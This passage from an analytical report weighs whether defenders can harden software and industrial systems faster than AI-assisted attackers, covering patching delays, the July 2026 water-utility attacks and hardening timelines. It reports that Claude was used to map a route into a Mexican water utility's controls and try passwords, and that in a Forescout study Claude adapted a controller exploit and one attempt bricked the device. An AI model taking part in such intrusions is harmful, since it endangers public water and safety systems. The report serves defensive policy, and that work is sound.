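More flaws stay open than this formula predicts. Given that half are closed in 55 days, it predicts that 69 per cent would be open after 30 days and 1 per cent after a year, but Verizon found 85 per cent and 8 per cent. Many organisations do almost nothing in the first weeks, when the attacks described above took place, and some never patch at all.

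### When attackers start before the patch

Patching quickly does not prevent attacks that begin before a patch is released. Two flaws in PHP, which researchers named PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit them on 17 October 2026, four days before the PHP project published fixes.

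Amazon watches for such attacks with honeypots, which are decoy machines that serve no customers, so any attack on them stands out. Its honeypots had caught attackers using an undisclosed Citrix flaw in 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days*. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that details of the PHP flaws leaked before the patch, and that OffSeq's honeypots received a first suspicious request about 16 hours before the fix. Those honeypots could only record attempts, so they could not show whether an exploit would have worked on a real server.

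Mass attacks began soon after the release, and attempts reached the millions, according to *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* (Riley, 2026). *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports "limited success" in the early attacks, and SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of break-ins. Many of the exploits circulating online were AI-written and did not work, which wasted defenders' time and probably attackers' time too. A week after the patch, however, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) described 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a network linked to the US government.

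Owners of old servers were worst off. The flaws go back to PHP 5.4, released in 2012, but OffSeq lists fixes only for version 7.4 and later. Anyone on an earlier version had to upgrade first, and programs written for the old version may not run on the new one.

In the meantime, a web application firewall can sometimes block an attack before it reaches the server. It inspects incoming requests and rejects those that look like a known exploit. Cloudflare's firewall stopped the PaperCut attacker at least once. Google Cloud advises organisations to turn on such filters as soon as possible, without waiting to test the patch. But the filters rely on known patterns, so they work better against disclosed flaws than secret ones, and an attacker may find a request that doesn't match any of those patterns.

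### Software that updates itself

A browser maker controls the program, the update and the channel that delivers it. *Google security advisory (AV26-904)* (Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 Google knew of an exploit for a flaw in Chrome. Chrome normally downloads a fix in the background, and the user only has to restart the browser, which takes seconds. Few other programs depend on Chrome, so there is little to test.

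Phones work in much the same way, although a whole operating system takes longer to install. Apple sends updates straight to iPhones, but many Android manufacturers first have to adapt Google's fixes to their own models. A cloud provider can repair a service for all its customers at once, without them having to do anything. Nappa and colleagues found that programs with automatic updates had significantly shorter median patching times.

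The campaign targeted the versions of PaperCut that customers run on their own servers, not the cloud version. Education accounted for 204 of the 440 compromised systems. GreyNoise thinks this mostly reflects who buys PaperCut, not attackers' particular interest in schools. Schools are among the owners who would gain most from automatic updates, because few have staff who could read an advisory, test a patch and restart a server within four days.

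### Reasons to wait

Automatic updates spread mistakes as fast as fixes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. The update contained new rules for detecting attacks rather than a patch, but it was also delivered automatically. Smaller failures are common. Microsoft's September 2026 updates stopped some computers from connecting to their company's network, and its October update disabled the controls of a feature that blocks untrusted programs.

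An update may even be malicious. In the same week as the PHP fixes, attackers planted harmful code in a release of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to AI models. Anyone who installed new versions immediately was at greater risk than someone who waited a few days. Another reason to test updates is that many AI-written patches are subtly wrong.

Administrators also know that most patching will turn out to have been unnecessary. Microsoft fixed a record 1,407 flaws in its scheduled October updates, and only one was a confirmed zero-day under attack. That is a good reason to patch internet-facing software first, but a weaker reason to delay Windows updates, because Microsoft combines its fixes into cumulative updates and a company that wants the one urgent fix has to install the others too.

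A short test takes little time compared with the delays that Verizon measured. Suppose an organisation patches half of its remaining vulnerable machines every three days. If it spends one day testing first, 50 per cent of its machines are still exposed on day four, instead of 40 per cent. With a two-week test, all of them would still be exposed that day. Software makers can further reduce the risk from a faulty update by sending it to a small share of machines and watching for crashes before releasing it to the rest. CrowdStrike had not done this with its faulty update.

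### What the rules require

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software or connected devices in Europe to report actively exploited flaws in their products. They must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main requirements start to apply, manufacturers will also have to provide security updates for a product's support period, normally at least five years. Where suitable, these updates must install automatically by default, though customers will be able to switch this off.

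In the United States, CISA publishes a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited and sets a deadline for civilian federal agencies to fix each one. CISA added the Chrome flaw the day after Google's announcement. The 2021 directive that created the list set a default deadline of two weeks for new flaws and allows CISA to shorten it when the risk is grave. The PaperCut attacker took much less than two weeks, making the last of the recorded break-ins six days after the advisory. Neither CISA's deadlines nor the European Act would have required a private school to install the patch.

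## Can power, water and hospital systems be hardened in time?

Operators can protect much of the equipment in power, water and hospital systems within months, mainly by restricting who can connect to it. Improving its software will take much longer, and some equipment will never get new software. Better code would have done little against most of the known attacks on water utilities since 2023, because the intruders found controllers on the open internet or tried obvious passwords.

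### Why this equipment is hard to update

Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and production lines. The most common kind is the programmable logic controller, a small, rugged computer. At a water tower, for example, it repeatedly reads the water level, runs a short program that an engineer wrote for the site, and starts or stops a pump.

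Such equipment often stays in service for 10 to 30 years. A power plant may shut down for maintenance once a year or less, and a town can't turn off its water for an afternoon to test an update. Some manufacturers have closed, and others have dropped old products. Rockwell Automation discontinued its MicroLogix 1100 controller in April 2022, so Forescout, which sells security for industrial equipment, expects no more patches for it. An AI model might be able to write a patch from the compiled program, but the owner may have no way to install it.

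Certification adds another delay. The maker of an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein, tests and certifies a particular version of its software. Changing the software can void the certificate until somebody repeats the tests, so a hospital can't safely patch the pump by itself. The US Food and Drug Administration generally lets manufacturers issue security fixes without a new approval, but they still have to validate each one. Since 2023, makers of new connected devices have also needed a plan for patching them, but that rule does not cover most of the devices already in hospitals.

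Many controllers also accept commands from any computer that can reach them. Engineers designed their protocols for machines in the same building, with weak or no checks on the sender's identity. Forescout warns that exposing one of these protocols, EtherNet/IP, to the internet can let a stranger read or change a controller's settings. If the protocol requires the controller to accept the command, patching its software can't fix this, and neither can rewriting it in Rust or proving that it follows the protocol's specification.

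### The July 2026 attacks on water utilities

On 30 July 2026, the FBI and EPA warned in *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* that utilities in at least seven states had reported attacks in the previous three days. The intruders had reached MicroLogix 1100 and 1400 controllers over the internet, changed the devices' network addresses and set passwords that locked the operators out. Some utilities lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes, and others had flooding. At least one found altered programs on its controllers.

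Cheek's *After the Minnesota Water System Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that attackers briefly shut down the city's well and treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota. CISA (2026) reported that some places had to tell residents to boil their water. According to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, the agency later counted more than 100 targeted systems but said no attack had caused significant disruption. That is hard to reconcile with the floods and boil-water notices, unless CISA meant national disruption. Officials suspected Iran, but Forescout found no confirmed link.

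Forescout also found no confirmation that the attackers had used a software flaw. Many exposed controllers have known flaws, but the attackers could have caused the reported damage without using them. The FBI says the attackers turned on password protection, which suggests it had been off.

In 2023, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard got into Unitronics controllers at US water utilities simply by using the manufacturer's default passwords, according to TechRadar's *US government confirms Iran is behind cyberattacks on water companies*.

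Attackers have already used AI in one real intrusion. IANS's *Hackers Used Anthropic’s Claude to Target Mexican Water Utility, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Claude found a route from a utility's office network to its control systems and tried a list of likely passwords. CraftedSignal's *Threat Actors Use Claude AI to Target Water Utility OT Assets* (2026) says the attempt on the control system failed.

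Some attacks exploit software flaws. Attackers linked to Iran have used one to bypass the login on Rockwell's Logix controllers, but according to Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities*, Rockwell has no patch for it. The WannaCry worm of May 2017 is a clearer case for patching, because it disrupted about a third of England's health service trusts through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

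Hospitals also depend on their suppliers. In March 2026 hackers with ties to Iran broke into the medical technology company Stryker and destroyed data, according to OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026).

### How much equipment is exposed?

On 3 August 2026 Forescout found 4,407 Rockwell controllers that anyone could reach over the internet, 2,844 of them in the United States. More than 70 per cent of the American ones were on mobile phone networks, probably because utilities use cellular modems to reach remote pumps. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) had counted 4,148 Rockwell devices a few days earlier, along with 4,117 Siemens controllers from one model range and 2,072 Schneider Electric devices of all kinds.

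Palo Alto Networks' *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026) gives a far higher count, nearly 20 million "OT-related devices" on the internet. That term could cover much more than controllers, so the figure is a poor guide to how many pumps an attacker could switch off.

The number of exposed Rockwell controllers fell from 7,814 in March 2020 to 4,169 in June 2026. At that pace, the number halves about every seven years, so roughly 2,000 would still be exposed in 2033. At least 349 of the controllers Forescout found in August, or 8 per cent, were MicroLogix 1100s, a discontinued model. The share past the end of support is probably higher, because other models may have lost support too.

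Manufacturers and researchers keep finding more flaws in this equipment. Infosecurity Magazine's *Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities Hit Record Highs* reports that 508 advisories covered 2,155 flaws in 2025, both records. *Launched*, from the industrial security company Dragos, found that 25 per cent of that year's advisories offered neither a patch nor any other remedy. The share without a patch may be higher, since some of the other advisories may have offered only a workaround.

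But few of these flaws need urgent repair. Dragos judged that 3 per cent required immediate action and 27 per cent required none. Owners could leave the other 71 per cent until the next maintenance period or protect the device in some other way. EmberOT's *ICS/OT Vulnerability Intelligence Report Highlights Gap Between Severity Scores and Real-World Exploitation* (2026) found that attackers were known to have exploited only 29 of 2,203 serious industrial flaws from 2024 and 2025.

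### Claude's attack on a controller

These numbers are low partly because exploits for controllers have been hard to write. In a 2026 experiment, Forescout tested whether AI makes it easier. Its researchers had a working exploit for a buffer overflow in one WAGO controller and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar controller. They gave Claude the exploit, the second controller's compiled software and a real controller to attack, but no source code.

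Claude succeeded, but it needed a lot of help from the researchers. They began with Claude Sonnet 4.6, switched to the stronger Opus 4.6 when Sonnet got stuck, and repeatedly steered Claude away from dead ends. The final stage took eight and a half hours of work over several days and cost $536 in model fees. The exploit could run any instructions on the controller without a password. Claude then produced two harmless demonstrations within 12 minutes. When the researchers asked it to turn the exploit into a tool for controlling the device remotely, one attempt permanently disabled the controller.

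The test covered one exploit on one device, and that device was not one of the models attackers hit in July. Forescout concedes that its researcher might have done the job faster and more cheaply alone. Daniel dos Santos, its head of research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "did not manage to construct the exploit entirely autonomously".

Newer models would probably need less help. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview wrote about ten times as many exploits as Opus 4.6, although that benchmark supplied the source code. The broken controller would be a failure for a spy but might suit an attacker who only wants to stop a pump. Defenders who let AI agents test live equipment also risk breaking it.

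### Protection without new code

The quickest protection is to take controllers off the public internet. The FBI and EPA advise utilities to put them behind a gateway that checks who is connecting, turn on strong passwords and accept commands only from known computers. Some controllers also have a key switch that blocks changes to their programs. EPA says such improvements are often changes in procedure, which even small utilities can make. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, which supplies about 135,000 people, never connected its system to the internet and largely escaped the July attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

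Suppose each exposed controller needs $1,000 of equipment and a day of a technician's time, which costs another $1,000. Securing all 2,844 American Rockwell controllers in Forescout's count would cost about $5.7 million, or 6 per cent of the Great Refactor's budget, and 100 technicians could do it in six weeks. The real cost would be higher, because somebody first has to find the owners and the devices. CISA warns that contractors may have installed modems that the utility never recorded. The FBI noticed that several victims had similar network setups from outside suppliers. These similarities may have helped the attackers, but they also mean that one supplier could secure many utilities at once.

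A utility can also put its controllers on a separate network with a single guarded link to the office. In Mexico, that might have blocked the route Claude found. A one-way link is stricter because its hardware can only carry data out, so managers can watch the tank levels but nobody can send a command back. A one-way link also blocks remote repairs, so it suits a staffed power station better than an unmanned pump.

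Manual controls limit the damage when these measures fail. In December 2015 hackers used stolen logins to cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers, and crews restored it within hours by closing switches by hand at the substations. The FBI says the harm to US water utilities in July depended partly on whether they could switch to manual operation. Hospital staff can run some drips by hand but not MRI scanners.

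Replacing a controller is often the only way to get one that checks who is sending commands. If controllers last 20 years on average, owners replace about 5 per cent of them a year, or a fifth by the end of 2030. The table compares rough estimates of how long these measures and rewriting would take.

| Measure | Time for one utility | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Take controllers off the internet and set passwords | Days to weeks | Forgotten modems |
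| Separate the networks | Weeks to months | Contractors' laptops and shared logins |
| Install one-way links | Weeks to months | No remote repairs |
| Practise manual operation | Weeks, then regular drills | Needs enough trained staff |
| Replace the controllers | Years | New devices can be just as exposed |
| Rewrite the controllers' software | Years, and usually only the manufacturer can do it | The protocol may still accept anyone's commands |

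### Utilities without security staff

A small water utility may have no security staff to do this work. The United States has more than 150,000 water systems, and FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026) says that 90 per cent of the sector consists of utilities serving fewer than 3,300 people. Only 1 per cent of community drinking water systems belong to the industry's centre for sharing warnings, because small ones can't afford the fees. Anthropic's Project Glasswing now includes some water suppliers, but an AI model that finds flaws is of little use to a utility that can't change its controllers' code.

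Public programmes reach only a small part of the sector. The US Department of Agriculture already sends technicians, called circuit riders, to help rural utilities, and in a year-long pilot they also gave security advice. They made nearly 300 direct contacts and completed 24 full assessments. At 100 times that rate of assessment, covering about 135,000 small systems would take 56 years, although many may have nothing a hacker could reach. In the pilot, utilities responded best to in-person visits and plain language, which are hard to provide on a large scale.

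A separate volunteer effort recruited nearly 450 experts over two years to help utilities in seven states. In August 2026 its organisers and the National Rural Water Association opened the Water Watch Center, through which security companies send small utilities information about threats and flaws. On 31 August the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot in Texas that offers utilities free help from government and industry. eSecurity Planet's *Project Watershed 250* questions whether small utilities can maintain the fixes once the experts leave.

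As of early September, Congress was considering money for more circuit riders and for membership of the warning centre. Federal law requires water utilities to assess their security risks only if they serve more than 3,300 people, and the industry's proposed minimum standards would mainly cover the same utilities. Indiana, Maryland and New York have their own laws requiring such assessments, and officials knew of no July attacks there. This is weak evidence that the laws work, because 12 of the 50 states were affected, and three states chosen at random would all have escaped 43 per cent of the time.

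### How much of the risk can better software remove?

Together, patching, rewriting and verification can probably address 10 to 30 per cent of the risk to these systems over the next five years. The upper figure comes from Verizon's finding that 31 per cent of breaches begin with an exploited vulnerability, and it assumes that utilities and hospitals resemble the organisations in Verizon's data. The lower figure is a judgement that allows for equipment that has no patches and owners who install patches late. Most of the benefit would come from securing office computers and remote-access systems. The share is probably below 10 per cent for direct attacks on controllers, because attackers have seldom needed a patchable flaw.

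That share is likely to grow as utilities take their controllers off the internet. Attackers will then have more reason to look for flaws in the gateways that control access to them, as they did in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. A gateway is easier to harden than the equipment behind it, because its manufacturer usually still supports it and an administrator can update it without stopping a pump.

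## Can hardening outpace AI attackers, and how long would it take?

Hardening can probably get ahead of AI attackers in browsers, phones and cloud services within one to three years. Company software would take about two to nine years, shared open-source libraries three to ten, and long-lived industrial equipment more than a decade. These ranges are our estimates. By the end of 2027 anyone will probably be able to download a model as strong as Claude Mythos Preview, so defenders will do most of the work while attackers have capable AI. Defenders should therefore start with the code that strangers can reach most easily.

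### When more searching helps the attacker

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens when attackers and defenders both search harder for flaws. In their model a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

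A × (N − D) / N.

Suppose the program has 100 flaws. If each side finds 25, about 19 of the flaws the attacker found still work, and if each finds 50, 25 still work. Beyond that point the number falls, reaching zero when both sides find all 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to a wall along a border. An army can walk around a wall that covers half the border, so the second half adds much more protection than the first.

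They concluded that better tools for finding flaws might help either side at first, but would decisively favour defenders in the long run if defenders could find most of the flaws, and find them faster than programmers added new ones. Automated tools might also find the same flaws more often than people do, which would help defenders because they would already know about more of the flaws that attackers discover.

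The model treats a flaw as closed as soon as a defender finds it. That simplification mattered less when finding flaws was the hard part, but by 2026 repairs had become the bottleneck. If defenders find D flaws but repair only a share r of them before an attack, the attacker's expected number of usable flaws is A × (N − rD) / N.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Usable if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair half | Usable if they repair 12% |
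|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 | 68 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

If defenders fix half or less of the flaws they find, there is no turning point, and more searching by both sides always helps the attacker. By November 2026, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the flaws Anthropic had reported in open-source software. That share should rise as they work through the backlog, so the last column is somewhat pessimistic. Mozilla, which has its own engineers to fix flaws, is much closer to the first column. Similar tools do not help the slower projects, because an attacker can exploit a flaw that the maintainers know about but haven't fixed.

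The 2019 model also leaves out new code. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) adds a steady supply of new flaws and a limit on how many a team can repair. The backlog keeps growing if real flaws arrive faster than the team can fix them. Overloaded teams also get worse at sorting reports, so serious flaws wait behind trivial ones.

Each delay is more dangerous when attackers write exploits faster. If a fix takes 30 days to reach a machine and an attacker needs 20 days to write an exploit, the machine is exposed for 10 days. If AI makes the attacker four times as fast, the exploit takes 5 days and the machine is exposed for 25.

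Faghani simulated 260 connected systems in which AI found flaws eight times as fast as before. When a few hubs linked the network, faster repair reduced risk more than separating systems from each other did. The risk score was 0.66 with twice the repair capacity, 0.83 with weaker links between systems, and 0.62 with both. This contradicts his abstract, where he writes that separation can do more than faster repair in such a network. He assumed the settings, so the ranking could differ in a real network.

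Spending only on repair would eventually fail too. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models a case in which patching keeps up but defenders' search for flaws does not, and attackers pull ahead by targeting flaws that defenders haven't found. Open-source projects are far from that point, since they have thousands of reported flaws waiting to be fixed.

### What the experts expect

Most forecasters expect attackers to gain first. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) explains that AI can speed up scouting a target and writing an exploit more easily than defensive work. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking anything. In the longer term AI may favour defenders, but only with sustained investment.

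Other experts gave similar answers in a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology. Cybersecurity Dive reports that 57 per cent thought AI was helping attackers more than defenders in the near term, while more than 80 per cent thought it very likely to improve every defensive ability the survey asked about. Caleb Withers of the think tank CNAS (2025) had found that AI historically helped defenders, but warned that more autonomous systems could reverse this.

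Anthropic expects a risky interim in which people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. After that, it expects developers to use AI to catch most flaws before release, making hacking much rarer. This is plausible for products whose makers still update them. But the company doesn't say how long the interim would last, and checking new code won't fix a controller whose manufacturer has closed. Anthropic also sells the tools it expects to help.

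Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, are gloomier about the near future. They warn of "a singularity event for cyber attackers", in which attacks improve faster than anyone can respond. They also describe four overlapping phases through which defence might develop, and call all of this speculation:

1. AI lets many more people search for flaws.
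2. Companies turn that searching into a routine service.
3. Developers find and repair flaws automatically before each release.
4. Organisations patch other companies' software themselves, without waiting for the vendor.

The first two have largely happened, with services such as CodeMender, Claude Security and OSS Scanner. Mozilla's plan to scan every change to Firefox is an example of the third. The fourth would help most with the old systems that worry pessimists, but it is the riskiest. Adkins and colleagues ask who would be liable if a customer's own patch broke something. AI-written patches are also still often wrong in ways that tests miss.

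In *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Andrew Lohn of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, doubts that the question has one answer, because attackers and defenders have many different goals. For example, AI might lead to more stolen data but shorter power cuts. He thinks that if defenders keep up with the discovery of new flaws, they could gain more than attackers, because they control the systems and can build in delays.

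The mathematical study *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) explains why attackers might benefit from scale. A worm repeats the same attack, so a defence that stops it once will normally stop it every time. AI agents could make each attempt different. If a network has three layers of defence and each stops nine attempts in ten, one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts then has a 63 per cent chance of success. An attacker who keeps a foothold after passing each layer needs about 30 attempts on average.

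In May 2025, Lohn called layered defences promising against large numbers of intelligent attackers. By December, he warned that they could break down against attackers who adapt, according to CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025). Delays are one remedy. If a system locks for an hour after each failed attempt, 1,000 attempts take six weeks, which gives defenders time to notice. Delays are less effective at protecting all networks than a single one, because an attacker with many targets can work on others while locked out of one.

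*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) forecasts that between 2026 and 2028, ordinary criminals will use AI services that adapt public exploits and guide them through a break-in, without becoming elite hackers. Uren wrote in June 2026, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, believed nobody could keep powerful hacking models from malicious users any longer.

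### How the forecasts have done

Few of these forecasts include both a number and a date. The table scores those specific enough to check, along with AISI's estimate of how fast models are improving at hacking. The prediction about exploits comes from Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (spring 2026).

| Forecast | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The length of hacking tasks that models can complete doubles every 8 months (AISI) | November 2025 | Too slow. AISI revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026 |
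| The next models will be especially good at exploiting flaws by themselves (Anthropic) | Spring 2026 | Right, but easy to predict |
| Many more open-source patches will arrive "soon" (Anthropic) | May 2026 | Half right. Patches rose from 97 to 629, but unfixed reports rose from 1,499 to 4,458 |
| Many other companies will match Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months (Anthropic) | June 2026 | Open until June 2027. OpenAI has already done it |
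| It is too late to limit access to powerful hacking models (Uren) | June 2026 | Too early |
| Criminals mostly get faster versions of known attacks (*Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense*) | May 2026 | Right so far, but runs to 2028 |

Anthropic deserves little credit for the second forecast, because it already had Mythos Preview at the time. The PaperCut campaign fits the last forecast well, since it relied partly on flaws from 2021.

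The forecast about access looked wrong within weeks, though it may soon prove right. In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models, both at writing exploits and at attacking a simulated network. But TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 took over that network, called The Last Ones, in one of 10 attempts. No model had done so before April.

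Other forecasts are too vague to score. In February 2026 Anthropic expected AI to scan "a significant share of the world's code" in the near future. XBOW's *The Chaos Phase* predicts a 24-month period with an "unprecedented spike in successful intrusions", but does not say how many intrusions would count as a spike. XBOW sells AI security testing, so it benefits if readers are alarmed.

Even precise forecasts about harm are hard to check, because many attacks go undetected and are missing from the statistics. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a rise in recorded attacks could come from AI or from better detection. A company that starts using AI to spot intruders may therefore report more break-ins while becoming safer.

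People also change their behaviour after a warning. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's abilities and Project Glasswing on the same day, so if few disasters follow, either the danger was smaller than Anthropic thought or the project worked. Attackers respond to money and politics too, so a war can increase attacks on water utilities even if hacking tools stay the same.

Counts of reported flaws are easier to get but measure harm badly. The public catalogue gained 93,450 CVEs in 2026 up to 9 November, according to VulnCheck, compared with roughly 48,000 in all of 2025. CESNET's *Overview of interesting vulnerabilities*, a bulletin from that month, lists 318 fixes from the business software company Atlassian and 204 for Chrome. Such counts rise when defenders search harder, so they can go up while software gets safer.

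Counting repairs would be a fairer test. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws by 2 November 2026. At the present rate of three to four fixes a day, maintainers will have fixed about 1,900 of them, or 37 per cent, by 2 November 2027. If they have fixed more than half by then, repair is speeding up.

### A timeline for each layer

How long hardening takes depends on who controls the software and how it reaches its users. The estimates below count a layer as hardened once 90 per cent of users run a version in which its owners have either moved the most exposed code to a memory-safe language, or searched that code with a model as good as the attackers' and fixed the serious flaws.

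Production means finding and patching flaws or translating code. Work on different parts overlaps, so each figure is the extra time a step adds after the previous one ends. The ranges are our judgements, based on the projects and patching data described so far. We count from January 2027 and assume that somebody has already agreed to pay.

| Layer | Production (months) | Review (months) | Release (months) | Installation (months) | Total | Slowest step |
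|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-updating products | 6–18 | 3–9 | 1–2 | 1–6 | 1–3 years | Finding and fixing flaws |
| Shared open-source libraries | 12–30 | 15–42 | 3–12 | 3–36 | 3–10 years | Review |
| Company software | 9–36 | 6–18 | 1–6 | 12–48 | 2–9 years | Installation |
| Long-lived equipment | 24–60 | 12–36 | 3–12 | 108–324 | 12–36 years | Replacing the machines |

**Self-updating products.** Mozilla searched Firefox heavily from February to October 2026 and was still fixing about 12 flaws a day at the end, so another 6 to 18 months of work seems likely. Releases every two weeks and automatic updates make the later steps short. The upper figure for installation allows for the time Android manufacturers take to adapt each fix to their own phones. A better model may then lead to another round of searching, which should be smaller if developers have scanned new code in the meantime.

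For **shared open-source libraries**, the target is the Great Refactor's 100 million lines of code. Reading them carefully once would take 140 to 280 person-years. A hundred reviewers would need 17 to 34 months, and maintainers would then have to accept the result. IFP's 15 Rust engineers would need 9 to 19 years on their own.

After a project accepts a fix, other people still have to get it into their products. *Brotli bug reaches far beyond Node.js (CVE-2026-111497)* (Zorz, 2026) reported that attackers were already exploiting October's flaw in the compression library Brotli, and Node.js alone had to issue new releases of three versions to fix it.

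The company software layer includes programs that companies write for themselves and products such as PaperCut that they run on their own servers. Review is faster than in open source because owners can change their own code without asking volunteers. But organisations in Verizon's data had not fixed 8 per cent of known exploited flaws after a year. Servers on unsupported versions need a full upgrade before they can be patched. Lohn wants governments to fund live patching, which changes a program while it runs and so avoids the restarts that administrators put off.

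If equipment lasts 10 to 30 years and owners replace it at a steady rate, replacing 90 per cent of it takes 9 to 27 years. Faster coding barely shortens that time.

### How the timeline compares with targets and attackers

IFP wants its 100 million lines finished before 2030. On these estimates, the libraries would be ready between October 2029 and the end of 2036, so the plan could meet its deadline only if every step went well and a funder committed the money almost immediately. IFP's August 2025 proposal allows three to five years for the work, and more than a year has already passed with only preparatory grants.

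Review time is also the main obstacle to Galen Hunt's goal of eliminating Microsoft's C and C++ by 2030. If Microsoft has a billion lines of C and C++, translating them at the pace of GitHub's port would take around 400 person-years, which the company could staff. Reading the code carefully once would take 1,400 to 2,800 person-years.

Attackers will have strong models before most layers of software are hardened. An open-weight model will probably match Mythos Preview between November 2026 and December 2027. Self-updating products such as browsers and phones would be hardened in December 2027 at the earliest, around the end of that range, and every other layer would take much longer.

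The models will also keep improving. If the length of hacking tasks they can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow fivefold by the earliest date for browsers and 130-fold by the earliest date for libraries. The trend is too uncertain to rely on for nearly three years, but even at the older estimate of a doubling every 8 months, the length would grow 17-fold by the earliest date for libraries.

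Safe languages and proofs can eliminate whole kinds of flaws, and even a better model can't help an attacker find a flaw that doesn't exist. This is their main advantage over patching, which has to keep pace with each new model. Lohn recommends more funding for provable security for the same reason. In his worst case, AI becomes very good at finding new flaws, which he thinks would be much less worrying if large parts of the digital world were provably secure.

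### What would change the answer

The library estimates depend most on how much checking people have to do and how much code is covered. The next table shows the effect of changing each in turn. The smaller target is 50 libraries of about 208,000 lines each, or roughly 10 million lines.

| Case | Time for open-source libraries | Earliest finish |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 million lines, with human review | 33–120 months | October 2029 |
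| All 100 million lines, with mostly automatic review | 19–84 months | August 2028 |
| The 50 most exposed libraries, with human review | 15–75 months | April 2028 |
| The 50 most exposed libraries, with mostly automatic review | 10–60 months | November 2027 |

Automatic review saves one to three years on the full target. It would need something like the validation engine IFP wants to build, which would check whether old and new code behave alike. IFP argues that this is realistic because AI models are often better at judging work than producing it. The record with security patches is a reason for caution, although translations are easier to check because the old program supplies the expected output.

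Choosing fewer libraries saves even more time and depends less on new technology. IFP's 15 engineers could read 10 million lines carefully in one to two years. The upper ends of the ranges stay high in every case because neither change gets the new code installed sooner.

If open-weight models catch up sooner, the work takes just as long but more of it happens under attack. Suppose the libraries are ready in October 2029. Attackers would have had an open-weight model matching Mythos Preview for 22 months by then if one appeared in December 2027, or 35 months if it appeared in November 2026. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders. The less preparation time remains, the stronger the case for quick measures such as recompiling with bounds checks over translations that will take years.

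### Which code to do first

Defenders can do a great deal of good without finishing any of these layers, as long as they choose well. IFP's criteria of wide use, few maintainers and good tests suit a translation project, but they leave out how easily an attacker can reach the code and what a break-in would gain. We would use six questions:

1. Can a stranger send data to this code without logging in?
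2. Would a break-in give control of a whole machine, or of a gateway that protects others?
3. Do many machines run it, including copies inside other products?
4. Is it running without a sandbox or other protection that would contain an intruder?
5. Can somebody check a new version, by using tests or by comparing it with the old one?
6. Can the new version reach the machines that need it?

The first four questions show how urgent the work is, and the last two help choose the method. A library without good tests may be a poor candidate for translation, but its users can still compile it with Fil-C or run it in a sandbox.

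Brotli does well on nearly all of these questions. It unpacks data that strangers send, other widely used software contains it, and engineers could compare a Rust version with the original on millions of files, as Google did with giflib. Dnsmasq is just as exposed, but a network protocol is harder to test and many old home routers will never receive an update. Dnsmasq's maintainers should patch it now, and owners of unsupported routers should replace them. The kernel's AMD graphics driver can wait despite its size, because an attacker normally has to be running a program on the machine already to reach it. A COBOL pension system has few memory errors to remove, so its owner would gain more from restricting who can connect to it.

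Attackers will respond by moving to code that defenders left for later. Their work will still be harder, because they usually need one flaw to reach the less exposed code and another to exploit it. A more serious problem is that defenders may misjudge which code is exposed. Log4j might have looked safe because it only wrote messages to a log, but those messages often contained text that strangers had typed. To identify exposed code, defenders therefore have to trace data through the whole program, and AI models that can read a large codebase should be good at this.

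The same reasoning suggests an order for the methods:

1. **In the first weeks,** owners should take controllers and unused services off the internet, turn on strong passwords and slow down repeated attempts to log in.
2. **Within a few months,** they should turn on automatic updates where a failed update would do little harm, and software makers should recompile exposed C++ code with bounds checks.
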